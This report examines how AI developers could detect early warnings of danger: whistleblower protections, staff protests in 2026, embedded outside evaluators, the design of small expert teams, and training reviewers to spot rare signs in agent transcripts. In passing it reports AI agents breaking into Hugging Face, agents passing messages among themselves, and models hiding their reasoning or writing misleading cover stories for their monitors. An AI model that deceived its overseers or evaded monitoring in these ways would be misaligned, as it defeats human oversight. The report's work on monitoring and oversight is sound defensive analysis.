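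Companies often revise these policies, so staff should check the current text. Staff also can't learn much from a policy about how a reporting channel works in practice. To earn trust, a company could publish each year how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them and how many led to a change.

### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws did not help the signatories of the 2024 letter, because the risks they feared weren't illegal. Two newer sets of rules fill part of this gap, and a federal bill would fill more of it.

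| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Apply to the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Not passed |
| **Who has protection** | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
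| **What they can report** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a specific danger |

SB 53 protects these employees when they report to California's attorney general, to a federal authority or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month and brief their directors every quarter. Monthly updates are better than none, but they can come too late. The agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face two weeks after the first alert.

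The act protects only a narrow group of people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who maintains a shared service might be the first to see agents misusing it, but would not be covered if their job did not include managing the risk of critical incidents. They would then have to rely on California's older law, which protects reports of illegal acts.

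A second difficulty is the kind of danger the law covers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. Someone with only a slight early sign might struggle to meet that standard, so the protection is weakest for the earliest reports, which are the most useful. A company can fix this by promising to protect any good-faith report, whatever the size of the danger.

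The EU's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's rules for the most capable models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and exchange messages with officials. The EU's whistleblower directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but European law probably wouldn't stop an American employer from firing them.

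The federal whistleblower bill would protect more people than SB 53 and give them six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would not offer them a financial reward. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. The House version had been in committee since May 2025 without a *markup*, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (November 26, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

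### The protests of 2026

Between September and November 2026, staff at the leading AI companies took their worries to the public and the press on a scale new to the industry. In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public post. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race.

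His former colleagues did not seem surprised. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. A dozen employees of several companies told The New York Times that people had been discussing the dangers in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some were urging top executives to pause development. Others formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

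Much of this was outside what a hotline can handle, so it does not necessarily show that the official channels failed. Coxon's main complaint was about the direction of two companies. More than 1,300 employees had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development across the industry, which no compliance officer could grant. A procedure like the nuclear regulator's would suit such disagreements better, at least where they concern a decision that the company can make alone.

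Fear also seems to explain less here than it did in Milliken's interviews. Nolan reports that two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed some of Coxon's claims and kept their jobs. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Futility may be the bigger obstacle for people in their position, who can say almost anything and still doubt that it will change the schedule.

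Not everyone is as free to speak as top AI researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) attributes these researchers' influence to their scarcity, with pay packages that reach hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. A contractor who reviews transcripts lacks this leverage, but may see more of them than a top researcher does.

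On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi presents the firings as a limit on how much dissent the company will tolerate, while OpenAI said the employees had broken the "deep level of trust" that keeps systems safe. Outsiders can't tell which description is fairer. The same was true in January, when OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation.

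A company's denials won't settle these doubts, because employees deciding whether to speak will act on what they suspect. Before dismissing anyone who raised a safety concern in the previous year, the company could have an outside lawyer review the decision. Some of these dismissals will be justified, and the review would make that easier for other employees to believe.

Mills (2026) gave the broadest account on November 24 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would put profit first, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

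An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to delays in training a recent model, which had given it time to add security. Those delays are better evidence than a promise if they cost the company money. But neither answer, as Mills reports them, addresses what happens to an employee's report.

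Two dozen people are a small part of the staff of two large companies, and those who talk to reporters are likely to be the least satisfied. Most of what they described is general alarm that a colleague couldn't check. But one claim is specific enough for someone with access to the transcripts to test. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If staff have reported this internally, they should be able to find out who investigated it and what that person found.

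## Setting up a small team of experts

A report is only useful if it reaches somebody with the time and skill to find out whether it is true, and few managers have both. As Clarke wrote in The Pennsylvania Gazette, the typical decision-maker's demanding job leaves little time to search for further problems, and governments mostly set up an office for a danger only after someone has discovered it. A small team of experts, or warning cadre, can do this work, but its founders have to decide its purpose and size, where it belongs, what information it can see, who pays it, who joins and for how long.

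### Teams that already exist

The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has trained "disease detectives" since 1951. Its founder, Alexander Langmuir, won support for it during the Korean War by pointing to the threat of biological attack. No such attack came, and the officers stayed in practice by investigating ordinary outbreaks. Each year the service recruits roughly 60 to 80 doctors, nurses, vets and scientists for two-year terms and posts many of them to state and local health departments. In 1981 Michael Gottlieb, a Los Angeles doctor who had seen a rare pneumonia in several young gay men, phoned Wayne Shandera, the EIS officer at the county health department. Shandera found another case, and that June they published the first report on what became known as AIDS.

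This record has not made the service secure. In February 2025 its first-year officers heard that they would lose their jobs, and that October some officers received dismissal notices during a government shutdown. The government reversed course within days both times. The service survived the year, but the episodes can't have helped it recruit.

NASA founded its Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Its few dozen full-time staff can call on several hundred specialists at NASA's own sites, in industry and at universities. Any NASA employee can ask for an assessment, and the centre runs its own tests as well as reviewing the project's. It has completed more than a thousand assessments, including some unrelated to spacecraft. In 2010, American road-safety regulators asked NASA whether faulty electronics were making Toyotas accelerate by themselves.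 The centre's team investigated for ten months and found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release. It also criticises other people's tests. In July 2025 it published a report on evaluations for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many of these evaluations relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions.

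Sentinel is a much smaller team. Its forecasters search each week's news for signs of a global catastrophe, estimate how likely various outcomes are, and publish the estimates. It also has volunteers who can help in an emergency. Because the forecasts are dated, outsiders can check their accuracy, which most warning teams don't allow. But Sentinel's members rely mostly on public information.

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also had *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a developer and study its models and safeguards.

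| Team | Size | Who pays | Powers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Epidemic Intelligence Service** | Roughly 60 to 80 new officers a year | US government | Investigates, normally at a state's invitation | Thousands of outbreaks since 1951, including the first AIDS cases |
| **NASA Engineering and Safety Center** | A few dozen staff, several hundred specialists on call | NASA's central funds | Tests and advises | More than 1,000 assessments |
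| **UK AI Security Institute** | More than 100 technical staff | UK government, about £66 million a year | Tests models by agreement with developers | More than 30 models tested by the end of 2025 |
| **Sentinel** | A handful of forecasters, plus volunteers | Donors | None | Weekly public forecasts since 2024 |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Six people from METR at Anthropic, four organisations at OpenAI | Varies (METR is a non-profit that takes donations) | Study what the developer has agreed to show them, and publish with redactions | Too new to judge |

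None of these teams can order anyone to stop. They depend on being right and on having someone who will listen.

### Mandate

Clarke wanted his National Warning Office to have a "broad, even intentionally vague" mandate covering threats that no part of government was dealing with. The mandate would exclude ongoing problems such as obesity. A broad mandate suits dangers that nobody has listed yet, but it makes work hard to refuse, and nobody can tell when the team has finished.

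A narrow mandate makes the team easier to hold to account. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three separate studies of a developer, covering its internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. A team can complete each study and defend its findings. But it might also ignore something alarming because the subject was outside its mandate.

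For a team inside a company, it seems best for the mandate to set a minimum severity of harm but allow any type. The team would investigate any sign of harm above that severity unless another team was already handling it. A team restricted to security might have misread the Hugging Face breach just as OpenAI's staff did. The mandate should also let the team open a case without waiting for a request.

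### Size and the night shift

The number of reports affects the size of the team less than one might expect. The imaginary company in the first section received 200 reports a year and passed on 20 as warnings. Suppose two experts each spend four hours on every report and another three days on each of the 20 serious ones. That comes to 2,560 hours a year (200 × 8 + 20 × 48). Someone on a 40-hour contract works an average of about 34 hours a week after holidays, sickness and training, so the job needs about one and a half people.

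Round-the-clock cover takes much more staff time. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 34 hours a week, keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people (168 ÷ 34 = 4.9). A team of six would have a total of 36 hours a week left for all its other work.

But the team also needs to cover nights and weekends, because agents run around the clock and more than three-quarters of the week falls outside office hours. At OpenAI, the June 27 alert came on a Saturday, the breach began two weeks later, also on a Saturday, and the alert that exposed it came on a Sunday.

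A small cadre needs an on-call rota, with one person on call and another as backup. If six members take turns being on call, each serves eight or nine weeks a year. Twelve trained reserves from other departments could take turns as backup, for four or five weeks each. NASA's centre draws on its specialists in a similar way. The reserves' usual managers should agree in advance to release them in an emergency, because they will not want to lend an engineer during a launch.

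Six people also can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of the METR team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." His firm sells security services, but the arithmetic supports his claim. If six people did nothing but read and spent 15 minutes on each transcript, they would get through 816 a week, less than 1% of the roughly 100,000 that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags.

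Software has to do most of the reading, but its output can be unreliable. The three outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A larger team would help a little, but it would probably help more to choose carefully what people read in full and to have them recheck a sample of what the software dismissed.

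### Place and access

A team in the research department would hear about odd results informally, but its members' promotions would depend on people who want to release the model. The security department already has logs and an on-call rota, but it may treat every problem as a security breach. Reporting to the chief executive gets quick decisions, but the team would then rely on the person who is also responsible for the launch date. A board director is more independent but slower to reach.

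A company can place the team with its engineers and let it take urgent findings straight to the chief executive, while a named director sets the team's budget, appoints its members and hears from it in private. The director needs a deputy because dangers can arise between board meetings.

The team also needs standing access to raw transcripts, monitor alerts, incident tickets and work chat. Granting access only on request would better protect the company's secrets, but the team can request only records it knows about. In May 2026, hardly anyone at OpenAI would have thought to request the messages that agents were leaving for one another. Standing access makes the team a target for thieves and spies, so the company should log the team's searches and withhold customer data unless a case requires it.

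### Close to the work or far from it

A team close to the work sees more, but it depends on people it may have to contradict, who explain the data to it and may later decide whether to hire its members. A distant team is freer but sees less. Sentinel could have published whatever it liked about the agents' message board, but its members had no way of knowing the board existed. The UK institute is somewhere in between. Developers can't cut its budget, but no British law requires them to hand over unreleased models, so the institute has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

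NASA tried to get round this by funding its Engineering and Safety Center from headquarters, so a project manager can't end an awkward assessment by refusing to pay for it. The Center has a chief engineer at each of NASA's main sites, close to the projects, but it reports through the agency's own chief engineer.

This arrangement protects disagreement, but it can't ensure that anyone spots the problem. In July 2005, on the first shuttle flight after Columbia, a piece of foam weighing about 0.4 kg broke off Discovery's fuel tank but missed the shuttle. The foam came from a part that NASA had considered removing but judged safe to fly.

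A year later, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to endorse the next launch because of foam on another part of the tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went well. In one respect this was a great improvement on Challenger, because the decision-maker had heard the objection and had to answer it. Yet the separate reporting lines still ended with Griffin, who was also responsible for the schedule.

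Many of the centre's specialists come from the sites whose work they review and will go back there, so they are not fully separate from those sites. The pool is also shrinking, since about a fifth of NASA's civil servants took offers to leave in 2025.

An AI company could copy NASA's separate funding by having its board set the cadre's budget two or three years ahead. Unlike NASA, it would also have to deal with members owning shares. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. In-house experts usually own shares in their employer. Someone with $1 million in shares who thinks a warning could cut the price by 10% has a financial reason to doubt it, because they could lose $100,000. The company could pay members cash instead of new shares while they serve, but this wouldn't affect the shares they already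 own.

### What came of the promise to embed evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". By December, Anthropic had mostly fulfilled its promise with one team, while OpenAI had begun a narrower arrangement.

Six METR staff now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can complain about them in public. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic wanted significant control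 over publication, so it seems to have made concessions. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't remove them.

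METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which took 11 weeks and used internal data and interviews, gives some idea of what close access can produce. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that this work began before the September promise and is separate from it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A team that can publish such a judgement about its host has some independence.

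Readers can't easily check the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, though secrecy also serves the company's commercial interest. A second outside team could help check METR's reasoning if it saw the same evidence under the same secrecy.

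On November 16, OpenAI announced its programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

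OpenAI sets tighter limits than Anthropic. It approves in advance which employees Apollo's team can talk to. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

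Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. This seems right, because someone who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company chat would not feel much like an employee. He also quotes a rule that matters for early warnings. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which makes refusing awkward for OpenAI.

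Evaluators who publish after months of study can find out whether a developer's monitors work, but even with perfect access they are too slow to provide early warning, because a breach can be over in a weekend. They complement an on-call team of experts, and their contracts should let them report an urgent finding to a named director the same day.

### Who joins, and for how long

The person responsible for the next launch should not choose the team of experts. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. Some control is reasonable when reviewers will see secrets, but a company can run security checks without picking the reviewers it likes. For an in-house team, a director could appoint members from open applications.

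Six people could cover most of what a developer needs: someone who designs evaluations and knows how they go wrong, a security investigator, an engineer who knows the company's own systems, someone who has trained large models, a statistician, and an accident investigator from an industry such as aviation. Biologists and chemists can be among the reserves. It makes sense to include both insiders, who know where the logs are and whom to ask, and outsiders, who have fewer friends to protect and may notice what insiders have stopped seeing.

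Character is harder to judge than skill. An interviewer could ask candidates about a time they told a superior something unwelcome and a time they raised a false alarm. Someone who can't think of a false alarm has either raised very few alarms or forgotten the false ones.

Permanent members learn a company thoroughly, but they also make friends and get used to its faults. EIS officers leave after two years, often for other public health jobs, where they remain useful contacts. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are enough for a defined study but probably not for learning what is normal there. Three-year terms look like a reasonable compromise for a small team. If two of six members leave each year, four always have at least a year's experience.

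Members should know that nobody can remove them early for an unwelcome finding, and that a job as good as their old one will be waiting when their term ends. Otherwise, they will have a reason to spend their last year pleasing their next manager. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An in-house team needs something similar, such as a rule that former members wait a year before working on a product they investigated.

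### How such teams fail

A team of experts can lose its access to information without anyone formally deciding to remove it. For example, a busy department may start sending summaries instead of logs, and the summaries leave out whatever their author thought unimportant. The team can also gradually lose its access to decision-makers, as when a monthly meeting with the director becomes quarterly and is later replaced by a slide in someone else's presentation. An organisation can easily check for both problems by counting how many cases the team opened from raw records and measuring how long its last urgent message took to reach someone who could act.

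The team can also fail because routine work takes up its time. Managers who respect the team will want its approval for every launch. If a company releases something each month and three members spend two weeks on each review, the reviews take 72 working weeks a year, more than a quarter of a six-person team's time. The EIS shows that ordinary cases can keep people sharp, but those cases were real outbreaks with unknown causes. Checking that a form is complete doesn't teach anyone to recognise a new danger. A written cap on routine reviews, perhaps a fifth of the team's time, would give its leader grounds to refuse further requests.

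Good members will also get better offers elsewhere. The UK institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for a leading AI developer. A company can also try to buy its assessors. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A developer can pay its own team of experts as much as its other researchers. Outside bodies can't match those salaries, so they have to offer interesting work, freedom to publish and terms short enough that people will accept the lower pay.

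Finally, the organisation may close the team after several years without a disaster, because it looks like an expense with no results. If the team did prevent a disaster, there may be little evidence of it. The US government closed the National Indications Center, where Grabo worked, in 1975, and in 2011 it abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. A company can make closure harder by requiring a board vote and published reasons. Budget cuts need the same safeguards, because a team can stay open for years without the resources to do its work.

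## Training people to spot rare signs

Members of a warning cadre will spend most of their time looking at things that turn out to be harmless. This prepares them poorly for the rare case that is dangerous, because people who seldom find what they are looking for become more likely to miss it. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain what someone is looking for, much like the base rate of reports.

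### Why competent people miss rare things

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of 3 to 18 objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Twelve people each looked at 2,000 pictures at the lower rate, so each saw only about 20 tools. After a long run of pictures without tools, they answered "no" in less time than it usually took to find a tool.

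Some of them may have seen the tool and pressed the wrong key out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff let half the participants in a similar experiment correct their previous answer. The other half missed 10% of the tools when tools were common and 31% when they were rare, even though the experimenters had warned them not to slip into saying "no" automatically. Those who could correct themselves missed 4% when tools were common and 10% when they were rare. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explained missed tumours, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on each scan.

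Radiologists missed rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This kept cancers at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that colleagues had missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew the second reading was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence, but people would presumably try harder when they think the patients are real.

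Most of the evidence suggests that people are more likely to miss targets when they are rare, even after training. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found this effect in trained screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no significant difference in the effect between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment that found no effect, even in novices, possibly because the task was too easy.

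People also tend to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who sees models cheat on tests every day may therefore still overlook a model copying its own files.

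Caruso and colleagues found that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they say "yes", and has no consistent effect on how well they can tell a target from anything else. Some of this caution is sensible. Suppose a reviewer wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, and *p* is the base rate. The reviewer should report a sign if it is more common in dangerous cases than in harmless ones by a factor of at least

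(1 − *p*) / *p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, this factor is 1 when half of all cases are dangerous and 99 when 1% are. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor at a base rate of 1% falls back to 1. Missing an agent's escape could easily be 99 times as bad as wasting an afternoon on a false alarm, so a reviewer who has become as reluctant to raise an alarm as rarity alone would justify is far too reluctant.

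All these experiments used pictures, whereas reading an agent's transcript involves at least as much judgement as searching, which could change the direction of the error. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous cases without being told whether they were right. As clear examples became rarer, people began to count milder cases as examples too. A transcript reader could come to flag too much or too little, so a company has to measure which way its own readers err.

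### What helps

Telling people to concentrate probably won't help much. The mammography researchers explain in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have little voluntary control over their tendency to miss rare signs. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other obvious remedies that have failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. Experiments with a second reader have had mixed results.

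*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven changes, and only one increased detection of rare targets. In that change, the group inserted short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, and told people after each picture whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues spread known targets through the work instead, and found that this helped about as much as a burst. In one of their experiments, students looked for the letters T and O among similar shapes. Detection of the letter that the experimenters planted most often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. In another experiment, detection of a letter that they never planted did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the planted letter, which may explain why. Planted cases may therefore do little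 to help people spot a danger that nobody has thought of.

Feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to say "yes" to rare targets when they got feedback after every case. A likely explanation is that nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing there. It seems best to give immediate feedback in practice sessions, where real signs are common, and on planted cases, but not on the hundreds of harmless transcripts a reviewer sees each week. Fleck and Mitroff's result suggests a simple addition, a button that reopens the last few transcripts.

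### A library of cases

Trainees need to see many real precursors in a short time, which ordinary work won't provide. A company can build a library for this purpose:

1. Collect signals that came before real incidents, starting with the tables from past failures.
2. For each one, find two or three harmless events from the same weeks that looked similar.
3. Remove anything that reveals the outcome, including later comments and the incident's name.
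4. Have two experienced people classify each case separately, and drop those on which they can't agree.
5. Show trainees one case at a time. They write down how likely it is to be a real danger and what they would check next.
6. Give them the answer and the reasons straight away.

A library of training cases needs harmless look-alikes as well as real dangers. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes a study in which false alarms rose when 98% of the bags in a simulated search contained a target. A library could start with real dangers in about half of its cases and reduce that share to a few per cent as trainees improve.

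The library also needs variety. In *Visual skills in airport-security screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people practise finding knives in X-ray images over five sessions. The participants got better at recognising knives but no better at scanning the bag, and part of the skill was specific to the images they had practised on. Practising on ten versions of the Hugging Face breach would probably teach people mainly to recognise that breach. The library should therefore include different routes to each harm, including some invented ones.

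Trainers can choose practice cases based on a trainee's mistakes. HSToday describes a training system that gives American airport screeners more practice with whatever they miss, such as guns or bombs. An AI developer could do the same for a reviewer who catches stolen passwords but overlooks tampering with test scores.

### Planting test cases

Many airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it added the image. If it did, the screener has to inspect the bag again with the image removed, in case there is also a real weapon.

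In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. But screeners scored higher on the planted images than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. A team's score on planted cases is therefore likely to overstate how well it spots real ones.

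An AI developer can plant warning signs in copies of real transcripts and mix those copies with the transcripts its reviewers read. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted cases and reveal each one as soon as a reviewer reports it, before anyone pauses a real system. Reviewers must treat every sign as real until then, or "it's probably a test" will become another reason to ignore an alert. The developer should also keep planted transcripts out of its models' training data, since a model could learn from them what reviewers look for.

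Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted signs. Their hit rate is 75%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%. After a training course, they catch 33 of 40, or 82.5%. This is weak evidence that the course worked, because even if it had no effect, two such tests would differ by three or more catches about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 75% to 85%, the company would need about 250 planted signs before the course and another 250 after it.

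Comparing individuals is even harder. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means differences in scores reflect only real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images, with more needed in later years, when average hit rates had passed 90% and most screeners' scores were bunched near the top.

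Airports can collect such numbers because their computers plant the images automatically, in this case in about 3% of bags. At the same rate, someone who reads 100 transcripts a week would see about 150 planted signs a year and would need eight months to reach 100, by which time the models would have changed. A small team should therefore use planted signs mainly to learn which kinds it misses. If reviewers miss all five signs of one kind, the team should act immediately, whatever the overall hit rate. It should also replace signs that everyone catches and ask reviewers whether any looked artificial.

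### A signal in a busy week

Someone who recognises a warning sign in a classroom may miss it on the day before a launch. In a simulation of multi-camera surveillance, people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). Those people had no other work to do, but reviewers also have meetings and messages.

A company can rehearse spotting rare signs a few times a year. Two organisers choose a busy week and write a signal that is incomplete, as real ones are. It might be a short ticket from a junior tester about an unexpected network request, filed late on a Thursday. They send it through the usual channel, among routine tickets. They record when somebody first opens it, whom that person contacts and what they decide to check. The organisers stop the exercise before anyone shuts down a real system, or immediately if a real alert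 comes in.

The discussion afterwards should focus on what people thought the ticket was. If someone saw it and set it aside, the organisers need to know what else that person was doing and what would have made it easier to ask for help. Staff should know that such exercises take place and that nobody will be disciplined for failing to notice one, because otherwise they will learn to spot exercises instead of signs of danger.

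### Premortems

In a 2007 Harvard Business Review article, the psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which a team imagines a failure and explains how it happened. Before a risky evaluation, the leader might tell the team, "It is three months from now, and our agents have broken into another company. How did it happen?" Everyone writes down reasons in silence for a few minutes. They then take turns reading out one reason each until nobody has any left, with the leader going last. For each plausible reason, the team writes down what the first visible sign would have been and who would have seen it.

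The last step turns the exercise into training, since it gives people something specific to look for. It may also partly make up for the weakness of planted cases, because a team can imagine dangers that nobody has seen.

The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that people are 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an event when they imagine it has already happened, and cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. That study examined people's explanations but didn't test whether they were correct. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. This is useful if they were overconfident, but the experiment couldn't show that they had found the real dangers. A premortem is probably still worth doing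 because it takes less than an hour.

### What forecasting training can and can't do

After noticing a sign, reviewers have to judge how likely it is to be dangerous. The best evidence that people can learn this kind of judgement comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the chances of political and economic events, and randomly assigned some to a short training course. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average different estimates and to watch for common biases.

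The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which in its simplest form is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. In 2016 Welton Chang, Mellers, Tetlock and a colleague reported that, over four years of tournaments, forecasters given less than an hour of training had scores 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters. An improvement of 10%, which would take a score from 0.20 to 0.18, is modest but very good for so little training.

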